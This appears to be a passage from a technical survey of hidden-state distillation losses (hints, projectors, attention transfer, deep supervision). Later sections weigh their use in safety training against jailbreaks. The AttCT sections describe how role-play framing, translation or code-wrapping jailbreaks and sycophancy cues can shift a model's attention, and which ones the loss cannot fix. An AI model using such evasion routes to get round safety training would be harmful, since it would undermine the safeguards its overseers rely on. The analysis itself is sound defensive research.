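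Part of the difficulty probably came from the starting weights, which Romero and colleagues drew at random between −0.005 and 0.005. A 3 × 3 filter over 16 channels sums 144 products, and by a rough calculation, weights this small make the layer's output about 30 times smaller than its input. The shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Stage one largely avoids this problem. In the 11-layer student, the guided layer is the seventh of nine convolutional layers, so only the last two and the classifier above them still had random weights when stage two began. Networks now have better-scaled starting weights, normalization and residual connections, and researchers routinely train far deeper ones without hints. The explanation with the best support in 2014 therefore concerns a problem that is now much less common.

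### How hints fared in later comparisons

In *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019) compared their method, CRD, with twelve others on CIFAR-100. CRD ranked first and plain output distillation second, ahead of all the older feature methods, which compare hidden states or quantities computed from them. With one pair of networks, the student reached 73.26% accuracy without a teacher, 73.58% with a hint loss and 74.92% with output distillation. In six other pairs, the teacher and student had different architectures. Seven of the older feature methods were tested on these pairs, and they beat output distillation in six of 42 comparisons, each time by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

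Like a hint, CRD is a loss on hidden states, but it is contrastive. It trains the student's vector for an image to resemble the teacher's vector for the same image more than the teacher's vectors for other images. It also applies to the last hidden layer, whereas a hint applies to a middle layer.

Hint losses do better in other comparisons. In *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation*, Miles and Mikolajczyk (2023) report that the hint loss beats output distillation on all ten pairs of networks they list for CIFAR-100, by 0.8 points on average. But some of this lead probably comes from better teachers. Miles and Mikolajczyk say that all results in this comparison come from one set of teachers, which are better than those of Tian and colleagues (the teacher in the example above has 76.46% accuracy in their paper and 75.61% in Tian and colleagues'). Yet the scores for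 output distillation match Tian and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so they probably come from those earlier experiments with the weaker teachers.

The training recipe can matter more than the type of loss. When Miles and Mikolajczyk reran output distillation with more varied image augmentation, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average, although better teachers may again explain part of the increase. With the new augmentation, CRD beat plain output distillation on nine of the ten pairs, but DKD, a refined output loss that treats the correct class separately from the others, beat CRD on five of them.

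Newer feature losses can beat plain output distillation, but the original hint loss has no consistent advantage over it. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (2020) found that hints performed about as well as output distillation on CIFAR-10, and attributed this to the two-stage training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Miles and Mikolajczyk report an error of 30.25% for a student trained without a teacher, 29.34% with output distillation, 28.62% with CRD and 28.37% with their own loss on the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-100, *Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling* (2025) reports beating CRD in every comparison. Researchers still use the code and teachers of Tian and colleagues, most recently in *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026).

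### What the projector does

In FitNets, the projector was there to make the two sets of activations the same size. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*, found that a projector improves distillation even when the sizes already match. Miles and Mikolajczyk explain this by working out how the projector changes during training. Let the rows of Z_s be the student's vectors for a batch of images, let the rows of Z_t be the teacher's, and let W be a linear projector. The loss is

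L = ½ ‖Z_s W − Z_t‖²

and gradient descent moves W in the direction

Z_sᵀ Z_t − Z_sᵀ Z_s W

The first product measures which student features occur together with which teacher features, and the second does the same for pairs of student features. W changes only a little with each batch, so it accumulates these relations over many earlier images. The gradient that reaches the student's vectors is (Z_s W − Z_t)Wᵀ, so every correction to the student depends on those earlier images too, through W. Miles and Mikolajczyk argue that a projector can therefore replace the large store of past activations that CRD needs for its comparisons.

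The same formula shows how a projector can block training. If the second row of W is zero, the second entry of the student's vector doesn't affect the loss and receives no gradient. More generally, W transmits almost nothing along directions where its singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its input) are close to zero. Miles and Mikolajczyk found that fewer singular values shrank towards zero in the setups that produced better students.

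Which setup was better depended on how the vectors were normalized before they were compared. In one experiment, a small MobileNet was trained with a RegNet teacher on a fifth of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 50.89% without distillation, 52.91% when every vector was scaled to length 1, and 56.09% with batch normalization, which gives each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the batch. With a different teacher and student, scaling to length 1 made the student slightly less accurate than training without distillation. How much a hidden-state loss helps can therefore depend on normalization, which its general formula leaves out.

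A larger projector isn't necessarily better. Miles and Mikolajczyk observed that the outputs of larger projectors became less correlated with their inputs, and they suggest that such a projector can learn features the student itself lacks. Since the trainer discards the projector afterwards, some of the apparent agreement with the teacher is lost.

Miles and Mikolajczyk's largest gains came when the teacher had a property that the student's architecture lacked. Convolutional networks treat an object the same way wherever it appears in an image, while transformers have to learn this from data. DeiT-Ti, a small image transformer, reached 72.2% on ImageNet by itself, 74.5% with the original DeiT distillation from a convolutional teacher, and 77.2% with their loss. The larger DeiT-S reached 79.8%, 81.2% and 82.1%, so the extra benefit shrank as the student came closer to its teacher. Distillation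 also gave the student some of the teacher's consistency across positions. In DeiT-S, the measured difference between a layer's response to a shifted image and a shifted copy of its original response fell from 1.52 to 0.04.

### Language models that start from their teacher's weights

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA tested hidden-state losses on language models in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). They pruned Nemotron-4, a model with 15 billion weights, down to about 8 and 4 billion, then retrained the remaining weights with the original model as the teacher. Pruning can reduce a model's width by removing attention heads and MLP neurons and shortening the hidden states, or its depth by removing whole layers.

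Their full loss combined cross-entropy on the true next token, the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's output probabilities, and a distance between the two models' hidden states. A linear projector mapped the student's smaller hidden states to the teacher's dimension. They continually reset the weight of the hidden-state term to the KL term divided by the hidden-state term, which worked better than a constant weight.

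Students that kept most of their layers did best when trained on the KL divergence alone. Adding hidden-state losses did not improve the final 8- and 4-billion-parameter models, which both kept all 32 layers. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend such losses only if pruning removes a large share of the layers.

A likely reason is that a pruned student inherits its teacher's weights and so already has a good starting point. The following figures from Muralidharan and colleagues give the KL divergence from the teacher before and after a short retraining on 1.8 billion tokens:

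| Student | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned in width only | 6.33 | 0.37 |
| Half the layers removed | 8.35 | 0.49 |
| Random starting weights | 12.27 | 2.34 |

Removing half the layers left the student further from its teacher, and hidden-state losses helped in this kind of case. This fits the starting-point explanation of hints, but Muralidharan and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and depth and width pruning also differ in other ways.

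The output loss alone was already effective. With equal computation, a pruned 4-billion-weight model scored 37.8% on MMLU after distillation, but only 24.6%, no better than guessing, after ordinary training. Later projects also compare only the outputs of teacher and student, including *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which compresses a Polish language model.

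### Language models with a separate teacher

Hidden-state losses look more useful when the student doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. *Beyond Logits* (Gong, Wang et al., 2025) treats the hidden states at successive layers as points along a path. Its method, feature dynamics distillation (FDD), adds two loss terms to output distillation. One matches the student's hidden states to the teacher's, and the other matches the change from each layer to the next, which in a transformer is what the layer adds to the residual stream.

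Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, compare hidden states through the predictions they would lead to. They use the logit lens, a technique that multiplies a middle-layer hidden state by the matrix normally used after the last layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U h_ℓ)

The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer ℓ. Teacher and student share a vocabulary, so their probabilities are comparable and the method needs no trained projector. Dhakal and colleagues add the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, with a weight of 1, to an ordinary output loss. Unlike a squared distance between hidden states, this divergence gives more weight to differences that would change the predicted tokens.

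The students were GPT-2 models with 120 and 340 million weights, and the teacher was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights. The scores below are Rouge-L scores averaged over five sets of instructions. Rouge-L measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. The teacher scored 23.52.

| Training loss | Student with 120M weights | Student with 340M weights |
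|---|---|---|
| Output loss only (reverse KL) | 17.56 | 21.02 |
| Hint loss (squared distance) | 20.38 | 21.26 |
| FDD, as run by Dhakal and colleagues | 17.94 | 20.98 |
| DistillLens | 21.12 | 23.72 |

Even the plain hint loss gave the smaller student most of the improvement, but it did little for the larger one. Similarly, the thinner student gained more in Romero and colleagues' face experiment. FDD hardly differed from output distillation, although Gong and colleagues report that it works well in their own experiments. A rival team may not run a method with its best settings. When Dhakal and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a student with 1.1 billion weights, it scored 25.48 with DistillLens and 24.56 with the best output loss.

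The improvement also depends on the measure, and for the smaller GPT-2 student it was larger in Rouge-L, which measures overlap in wording with the reference answers, than in GPT-4o mini's ratings. DistillLens raised Rouge-L by over 6 points on two of the instruction sets, but by 2 points or less on the other three. On one of those three, GPT-4o mini rated the student's answers 14.4 with the output loss and 15.0 with DistillLens, while it rated the teacher's 23.9.

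Changing the training text can help as much as changing the loss. MiniLLM, an output-distillation method in which the student learns from text it generates, reached 21.32 with the smaller student, slightly above DistillLens. Combining the two methods gave 21.86. DistillLens is faster because generating text during training is slow, but the comparison shows that an output loss on better-chosen text can provide part of the benefit of a hidden-state loss.

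Hints are also still used to speed up large models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large model checks them all at once. *DREAM-S* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) trains the early layers of the draft model to match middle-layer activations of the large model.

### When the teacher is the same model

Most safety losses use the same model before safety training as the teacher, so the student starts with all of the teacher's weights and doesn't need hints to reach a good starting point. The closest cases above are the pruned students of Muralidharan and colleagues that kept all their layers, which gained nothing from hidden-state losses. But that result concerns performance on ordinary text, while safety training aims to change behaviour on particular inputs.

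The retain loss is a hint loss that starts at zero, because the activation h on harmless text equals its target h⁰ before the first step. With a squared distance, the gradient with respect to h is 2(h − h⁰), which is also zero at the start, so the other terms of the loss determine the first step. Once they have moved the activations, the retain loss pulls back with a strength that grows with the drift. RR's retain distance is unsquared, so it pulls with the same strength however small the drift. In both cases, the retain loss limits change and doesn't lead the model to a better starting point. If the FitNets experiments are a guide to the retain loss's value, the relevant explanation is therefore regularization, which has the weaker support.

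ACT is more like an original hint in that its loss is above zero from the start, because the activations on the wrapped prompt differ from those on the plain prompt. But its target comes from the model itself, which already produces those activations on the plain prompt, rather than from a more capable network. Training has to make the model produce them despite the added text. A FitNets student had to learn to classify images from scratch, so its large gains in trainability are weak evidence of how well ACT should work.

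The shared starting coordinates also make a projector unnecessary. Chen and colleagues and Miles and Mikolajczyk found that adding one anyway helped, but their students had to learn from a different network. In a retain loss, a trained projector could do harm. If training rotated the activations at one layer, the projector could learn the reverse rotation and keep the loss near zero, while the model's later layers would receive vectors they can't use. A distilled student can adapt its later layers, as FitNets do in stage two, but RMU leaves every layer above the chosen one frozen. Comparing the activations directly prevents this problem.

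## Attention transfer and other matched summaries

A hint loss compares every activation in a layer, and a small student may not have the capacity to match them all. An alternative is to compare only a summary of the activations, such as how active the layer is at each place in an image. The student can then develop its own features, provided its summary matches the teacher's.

This freedom is also the main risk, because two networks can have the same summary even if they respond to different things in the image. The success of such a loss therefore depends on whether the summary keeps the information that matters for the task.

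### Attention maps in image networks

In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) trained students to match where in an image the teacher's activations are large, a method they called attention transfer. They assumed that the absolute value of an activation indicates how important it is for a given image. In the middle layers of a face-recognition network, for example, activations were highest around the eyes, nose and lips. More accurate networks also had peaks in places where weaker networks had none.

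Let A be the activations of a convolutional layer, with C channels on a grid of H × W places. The method has four steps:

1. At each place, square the activations and add them up over the channels: M(y, x) = Σ_c A(c, y, x)²
2. Flatten the map M into a vector Q with H · W entries.
3. Divide Q by its length ‖Q‖.
4. Measure the distance between the student's vector and the teacher's.

The full loss is

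L = L_label + (β/2) · Σ_j ‖ Q_S,j / ‖Q_S,j‖ − Q_T,j / ‖Q_T,j‖ ‖

where S and T stand for student and teacher, j runs over the chosen pairs of layers, and β is a weight. Step 1 removes the channels, so the two networks can have different numbers of them and the method needs no projector.

The following invented example has a 2 × 2 grid and two channels. Each cell in the network columns gives the values of channel 1 and channel 2.

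| Place | Network A | Network B | Sum of squares (both) | Normalized (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Dividing the vector (4, 2, 2, 1) by its length, 5, gives the last column. Suppose channel 1 responds to fur and channel 2 to metal. Network A then detects fur at the top left and network B detects metal there, but their attention maps are identical, so the attention term is zero. A hint loss without a projector would be ½ · (2² + 2²) = 4. Overall scale doesn't affect the attention term either, because tripling all activations multiplies the map by nine and step 3 removes that factor. Moving the peak does change the attention term. A network with the map (1, 2, 2, 4), whose peak is at the bottom right, is at a distance of 0.85 from the other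 two after normalization.

### Results against hints and output distillation

Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared the methods on CIFAR-10. Their version of a hint loss matched full activations, using a small convolution as the projector where the shapes differed. The table gives the median percentage of test images each student misclassified over five runs. The teacher and student in the first row are Network-in-Network models, and the others are residual networks with the depths shown.

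| Student and teacher | Labels only | Hints | Attention transfer | Output distillation | Attention and outputs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin and wide | 9.38 | 9.05 | 8.93 | 8.55 | 8.33 | 7.28 |
| 16 layers, wider 16 layers | 8.77 | 8.51 | 7.93 | 7.41 | 7.51 | 6.31 |
| 16 layers, 40 layers | 8.77 | 8.62 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 8.01 | 6.58 |
| Wide 16 layers, wide 40 layers | 6.31 | 6.24 | 5.85 | 6.08 | 5.71 | 5.23 |

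Attention transfer beat hints on all four pairs. On average it lowered the error by 0.57 points, compared with 0.20 for hints and 0.70 for output distillation. It beat output distillation only on the two pairs with a much deeper teacher, by 14 and 23 images out of 10,000. Using attention transfer and output distillation together gave the best result on three of the four pairs, so the attention map seems to provide information that the outputs lack.

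The hint loss and attention transfer both made training converge much faster, but only attention transfer greatly improved the final accuracy. This may be because matching every channel, as the hint loss requires, uses up capacity that a small student needs for classification. Zagoruyko and Komodakis suggest instead that attention maps carry information that is more important for transfer than full activations. That explanation is less likely, because the maps are computed from the full activations and can't contain anything they lack.

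On ImageNet, attention transfer reduced the error of an 18-layer student from 30.4% to 29.3%, while its 34-layer teacher had an error of 26.1%. Zagoruyko and Komodakis could not get output distillation to work on ImageNet with their CIFAR settings, but it does work in later comparisons, including Miles and Mikolajczyk's. When Zagoruyko and Komodakis fine-tuned networks to recognize bird species, attention transfer and output distillation each lowered the error from 28.5% to 27%. On indoor scenes, attention transfer lowered it from 28.2% to 27.1%, and output distillation only to 28.1%.

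### Batch means and pairwise distances

Many readers will know the phrase "feature matching" from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where it has another meaning. A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns random numbers z into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these images from real ones. Salimans and colleagues, in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), trained the generator on

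L = ‖ mean of f(x) over real images − mean of f(G(z)) over generated images ‖²

where f gives the activations at a middle layer of the discriminator. The aim was to make training more stable by keeping the generator from adapting too closely to the current discriminator.

The summary is an average over many images, so the loss doesn't constrain any single one. If a feature is 0 in half of the real images and 2 in the other half, a generator that always produces a value of 1 matches the mean, even though no real image has that value. The features come from the discriminator, not the generator, so this loss, like a perceptual loss, measures the generator's outputs. Similarly, a safety loss that compared only the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts would still allow the activations on individual prompts to be far from the average.

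Relational distillation summarizes how a network arranges a batch of examples relative to each other. Park and colleagues introduced it in *Relational Knowledge Distillation* (2019). One version compares distances between pairs, in a formula that *Look Through Masks* (2024) later used to train face recognition on partly covered faces:

ψ(t_i, t_j) = ‖t_i − t_j‖ / μ

L = Σ l_δ( ψ(t_i, t_j), ψ(s_i, s_j) )

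Here t and s are the teacher's and student's vectors, μ is the average distance between pairs in the batch, and l_δ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. If three teacher vectors are 3, 4 and 5 apart, the normalized distances are 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Student vectors that are 6, 8 and 10 apart have the same normalized distances, so the loss is zero. Another version compares the angles of the triangle formed by each set of three examples. Park and colleagues found that this version often converged faster and performed better.

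Distances and angles stay the same when the student's whole space is shifted or rotated. This invariance is convenient for a student that learns its later layers anyway, but in a retain loss it would cause the same problem as a trained projector.

### Attention weights in transformers

In a transformer, "attention" refers to something else. The map in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's method is a description of a convolutional layer, and no other layer takes it as input. Transformer attention weights are part of the computation, since each head uses them to average the value vectors of the tokens it reads from:

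output = softmax(QKᵀ) V

The attention weights in the matrix softmax(QKᵀ) determine which tokens information comes from, and the value vectors in V determine what that information is.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tested how much of a trained network's advantage comes from its attention weights. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Their teacher had learned to fill in hidden patches of photographs. The students had the same architecture but random starting weights. In "attention copy", the student uses the teacher's attention weights in place of its own, both during and after training. In "attention distillation", the student computes its own attention weights, and training adds a cross-entropy between these and the teacher's to the ordinary label loss. The table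 compares the students' accuracy with that of a network trained from scratch and that of the teacher after full fine-tuning on ImageNet labels.

| Test images | From scratch | Fine-tuned teacher | Attention copy | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new test set of the same kind) | 72.4 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 51.9 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
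| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 38.0 | 45.2 | 43.1 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 32.0 | 56.5 | 48.9 | 54.3 |

On ImageNet itself, attention distillation did as well as fine-tuning all the teacher's weights. Distilling from an untrained teacher reduced accuracy to 76.3%, so the content of the attention patterns mattered. Li and colleagues also found that the students' hidden states differed from the fine-tuned teacher's about as much as those of a network trained from scratch. The students had therefore matched the summary but learned different features, as the 2 × 2 example allows.

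This freedom made the student less accurate on unfamiliar images. It matched the fine-tuned teacher on ImageNet but scored 0.5 points lower on the new photographs of the same kind and 2.2 to 2.8 points lower on the other three sets. Li and colleagues infer that pre-trained features help under distribution shift even when they make no difference on familiar data. The gap was larger when the task changed. On the 2017 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, attention distillation reached 69.3%, below fine-tuning at 75.9% but well above training from scratch at 49.7%.

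Later tests showed that attention transfer helps with only some teachers. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. Seven families helped a standard student. The other four, including the widely used CLIP and DINOv2, left the student up to 5.1 points less accurate than one trained from scratch. Raising the weight of the attention loss made these failures worse.

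The cause was a difference in architecture. The four families have components that the standard student lacks, such as a learned scaling of each block's output. When Qin and colleagues added these components to the student with random weights, attention transfer helped in all four families, even though the components lowered accuracy without it. When they copied weights directly from one successful teacher, the MLP blocks alone raised accuracy by 11.7 points and the attention blocks alone raised it by 5.7. Attention patterns are evidently useful, but much of what a trained network has learned is in its MLPs.

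### Converting language models to linear attention

The largest experiments with attention losses on language models convert existing models to linear attention, because training a linear-attention model from scratch takes a lot of compute. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product of two vectors, φ(q) · φ(k), where q and k are the query and key vectors that determine the weights. The model can then keep a running total over past tokens and do the same amount of work for each new one.

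Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, did this in two stages. They first froze the model and trained only the functions φ, to make the output ŷ of the linear attention match the output y of the original:

L = mean of (y − ŷ)²

They then replaced the original attention and fine-tuned the model on next-token prediction with LoRA. They call the first stage "attention transfer", but it matches attention outputs, which are weighted averages of value vectors, rather than activation maps or attention weights. Matching outputs takes much less memory than matching weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the text's length. Hedgehog, an earlier method, matched the weights. Outputs don't fully determine the weights. If two tokens have the same value vector, any division of attention between them gives the same output.

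FitNets also train with a hidden-state loss first and an output loss afterwards, and the first stage again helped most where the output loss alone failed. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 78.8% on MMLU before conversion, 67.7% after both stages, and only 28.7% when the first stage was skipped, which is little better than guessing. For the 8-billion-parameter version, skipping the first stage lowered the score by only 3.4 points.

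However, the match was partly misleading. LoLCATs uses linear attention for older tokens and ordinary attention for the most recent 64, and the loss compares only their combined output with the original. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, switched off one part at a time in the published 8-billion-parameter model. Its average score on six tests was 71.1% with both parts, 71.5% with only the recent tokens, and 34.0% with only the linear part, the same as with no attention at all. On most of the tests, the model had recovered its performance without using the linear attention that the conversion was meant to introduce, although removing it did lower the MMLU score from 58.9% to 55.6%.

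To find the cause, Benfeghoul and colleagues trained φ for Mistral-7B with three different losses and then tested the linear part alone, without fine-tuning:

| What the loss matched | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46.9% |
| Output of linear attention alone | 47.2% |
| Combined output of both parts | 35.4% |
| No attention | 34.4% |

Matching outputs worked as well as matching weights, provided that the linear part had to produce the output by itself. Matching the sum caused the problem, because that loss doesn't determine how much each part contributes. ACT has a similar gap because it compares the residual stream after each layer, which determines the layer's total contribution but not how it is split between the attention block and the MLP.

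Later projects differ in what they match. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) converted models with up to 72 billion parameters using 350 to 700 million tokens of text, less than 0.005% of the tokens used in the original training. Its method matches attention outputs, as does the final alignment step in *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, *Attention to Mamba* (2026) builds on Hedgehog. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in vision transformers, copying the original attention projections into a linear model barely helped and sometimes did harm, whereas training the linear model to match the attention outputs closed most of the gap to the original model. When the mechanism that uses the attention weights changes, matching its output is safer.

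### What AttCT leaves free

AttCT, the consistency loss on attention weights, resembles the attention distillation of Li and colleagues, except that the teacher is the same model on the plain prompt. Teacher and student therefore have the same architecture, which rules out the mismatch that caused the failures in vision transformers. They also start with the same features, so the student needs to change only a little and probably changes less in ways that matching attention weights doesn't constrain. Gautam and colleagues found that training on any one of AttCT, ACT or MLPCT also lowered the other two losses, so training on AttCT also moved activations that it doesn't compare towards their targets.

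But the loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its output is (0.8, 0.2). If a jailbreak swaps the two value vectors but leaves the weights unchanged, the output becomes (0.2, 0.8) and the loss for this head stays at zero. AttCT can correct the values only if they affect the attention weights of later layers. No layers follow the last one, so its values get no training signal.

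The method is best suited to failures in which added text draws attention away from the question. When a prompt with an arithmetic question mentions that an expert prefers answer (B), a sycophantic model may attend to that remark instead of the arithmetic. Its attention on the plain prompt, without the remark, is a sensible target because the question is the same and the model can answer it. Similarly, a role-play story can draw attention away from a harmful request that the model would refuse if asked plainly. In both cases, the two versions of the prompt share most of the relevant tokens, and the error is at least partly due to misplaced attention.

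Other failures offer nothing useful to match:

- If a model complies with a plainly worded harmful request, its attention on that request is already the target, and AttCT would preserve the behaviour.
- If an attacker translates the request or hides it in code, the two versions share few tokens, so there are few attention weights to compare.
- If the model reads the right words but misjudges them, the fault may lie in its value vectors or MLPs, which the loss doesn't compare directly.
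- If the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, the model's attention on a question may look much the same whether or not it can recall the answer.

Hidden-state losses are also poorly suited to failures that develop over the course of a response. Gautam and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes increasingly frustrated as a user keeps rejecting its answers. The frustration appears in the replies, but these losses compare hidden states only on the parts of the prompt that both versions share. For such cases, Gautam and colleagues recommend output losses because they specify the desired reply directly.

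## Classifiers attached to intermediate layers

Deep supervision uses the same labels as the output loss, so it doesn't need a teacher as hint losses and attention transfer do. The trainer attaches small classifiers to middle layers and trains each one, together with the layers below it, to predict the correct class. The trainer removes these classifiers after training, so they add no computation when the finished network runs.

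The loss from classifiers attached to intermediate layers is the easiest of the older hidden-state losses to adapt to safety, because it uses labels, and "harmful" and "harmless" are labels. But later evidence has weakened the first explanation of why it works, and it lowers accuracy on some networks.

### Companion classifiers

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a classifier to every hidden layer of an image network. They reasoned that a classifier does better on features that already separate the classes, so its accuracy at a hidden layer indicates how good that layer's features are. Training can then improve the features directly. The full objective is

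L = ‖w_out‖² + ℓ(w_out) + Σ_m α_m · max(0, ‖w_m‖² + ℓ(w_m) − γ)

where w_out is the weights of the final classifier, w_m is those of the "companion" classifier at hidden layer m, and α_m sets how much that companion counts. The squared norms discourage large classifier weights. The loss ℓ compares the score s of the correct class y with the score of every other class k:

ℓ = Σ_{k≠y} max(0, 1 − (s_y − s_k))²

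If the correct class scores 2.0 and a wrong one 1.4, the lead is 0.6 and that pair adds 0.16 to the loss. A lead of 1 or more adds nothing.

A companion term stops affecting training once it falls to the threshold γ. If γ were 0.5, for example, a term of 0.8 would add 0.3 · α_m to the objective, while a term of 0.5 or less would add nothing and send no gradient. Lee and colleagues could also shrink α_m as training went on. Both measures serve to make the output loss dominate by the end of training.

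Attaching a classifier to an intermediate layer is claimed to help early layers by giving them a shorter path to the loss. Suppose each layer of an eight-layer network shrinks the gradient tenfold. The gradient from the output passes through seven layers to reach layer 1, which shrinks it to a ten-millionth of its original size. The gradient from a classifier at layer 4 passes through only three, which shrinks it to a thousandth.

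Lee and colleagues built their networks from the layers of an earlier design, Network in Network, so that design is the closest comparison. The table gives the percentage of test images each misclassified.

| Test set | Network in Network | With deep supervision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.41 | 9.78 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented training images | 8.81 | 8.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.68 | 34.57 |
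| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.35 | 1.92 |

The improvements are small but consistent. On MNIST, the networks with and without companions both reached a training error near zero, and only the test error differed. This suggests that the companions worked as regularization there, since the ordinary network also fit the training data.

Lee and colleagues also offered a proof of faster convergence, which they called "somewhat loose". It assumes that, near the best solution, the output loss and the companion losses are both strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and have their minimum at the same weights. In support, they argue that if layer m separates the classes well, the layers above can copy its output, and the final classifier will do as well as the companion. That is true, but it shows only that the final classifier need not be worse than the companion. Other weights, with poorer features at layer m,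 might still give a better final classifier. Lee and colleagues raised this concern and answered that their experiments showed no such interference, but their networks were fairly shallow, and the later evidence of interference comes from deeper ones.

### Attaching a classifier where the gradient vanishes

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, took the shorter path literally and used the gradient to decide where a classifier should go:

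1. Train the network for 10 to 50 steps on the output loss alone.
2. Plot the average size of the gradient at each layer.
3. Attach a classifier after the layer where the average falls below 10⁻⁷.

In a network with eight convolutional layers, the side classifier was attached to the fourth. The loss became L_output + α · L_side, with α starting at 0.3. The output loss sends gradients to all eight layers, while the side loss sends them only to layers 1 to 4. After each epoch t of N, α is multiplied by (1 − t/N). Applied as written over the 65 epochs of the ImageNet run, this rule lowers α to about 0.12 after 10 epochs and below 0.01 after 20, so the side classifier matters mostly at the start.

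The classifier was a small network with a convolution and several further layers. Wang and colleagues found this design important because the features of early layers are too noisy to classify directly.

On ImageNet, the eight-layer network had an error of 33.8%, compared with 34.7% for the same architecture without the side classifier. On Places, a dataset of scene photographs, test accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 53.8%. For the comparison networks, Wang and colleagues first trained a five-layer network and copied its layers into the deeper one, instead of starting from random weights. The experiment therefore shows that deep supervision can replace this pretraining, with slightly better results and less training time (five days instead of six on ImageNet). It doesn't show how well the deeper network would have done from random weights without the side classifier.

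### Corrections from later networks

GoogLeNet, Google's 22-layer entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, had side classifiers at two of its middle layers. These were also meant to bring useful gradients to the lower layers. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) withdrew that explanation. Networks with and without side classifiers improved at virtually the same pace until both were accurate. Near the end of training, the network with side classifiers pulled ahead and reached a slightly higher plateau. Removing the lower classifier, which was closest to the layers it was meant to help, did no harm.

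The paper concludes that the side classifiers act as regularizers, because the main classifier did better when the side branch included batch normalization or dropout, a technique that randomly switches off activations during training. This evidence is indirect, but the timing of the improvement is also hard to reconcile with the original account, since better gradients for early layers should speed up the beginning of training.

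Wang and colleagues' measurements may still be right for their own networks, whose gradients did vanish. But Sun, Yao and colleagues note in *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) that modern image networks usually converge without help and rarely use side classifiers.

Adding a classifier to an intermediate layer of a residual network can make the final classifier less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted a network that could stop early on easy images, which requires classifiers at several depths. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, they tested how an intermediate classifier affects the final one by adding a single classifier to a ResNet at one of six evenly spaced positions and training both with equal weight on CIFAR-100. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7% relative to the same network without the added classifier,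 and the drop was larger when the added classifier was placed earlier.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the early classifier makes nearby layers produce features it can use immediately and discard information that later layers need. The early classifier harmed a DenseNet much less than the ResNet, which supports this explanation. Each DenseNet layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers side by side, so it can still use information that an intervening layer has lost. A transformer resembles the ResNet more closely, because its blocks add to a shared vector and later layers have no separate copy of what earlier layers added.

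The form of the classifier also matters. When Sun and colleagues attached simple classifiers to two middle layers of an 18-layer ResNet, ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.17 percentage points. When they built the side branches from the same kind of blocks as the main network, accuracy rose by 0.60 points. A plausible reason is that a branch with several layers can separate the classes itself, while a simple classifier needs the shared layer to have already separated them.

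They gained more, 2.38 points in total, by also training every classifier to match the class probabilities of the others:

L_match = Σ_{m,n} H(f_m, f_n)

Here f_m and f_n are the probabilities from classifiers m and n, H is the cross-entropy, and f_m is treated as a constant, as a teacher's output would be. The network trained this way had the highest training error of the four and the lowest test error, which is again consistent with a regularizing effect. Sun and colleagues also compared a fixed weight on the side losses with one that fades out and found similar performance. The harm from simple classifiers is therefore unlikely to come only from applying their losses for too long.

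Li and Chen (2020), in *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives*, suggest another possible cause. Classifiers at different depths may require different changes to the early layers they share, in which case their gradients partly cancel. Li and Chen's remedy also makes the classifiers' predictions agree, but it chooses new attachment points at random in every epoch.

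### What later layers lose

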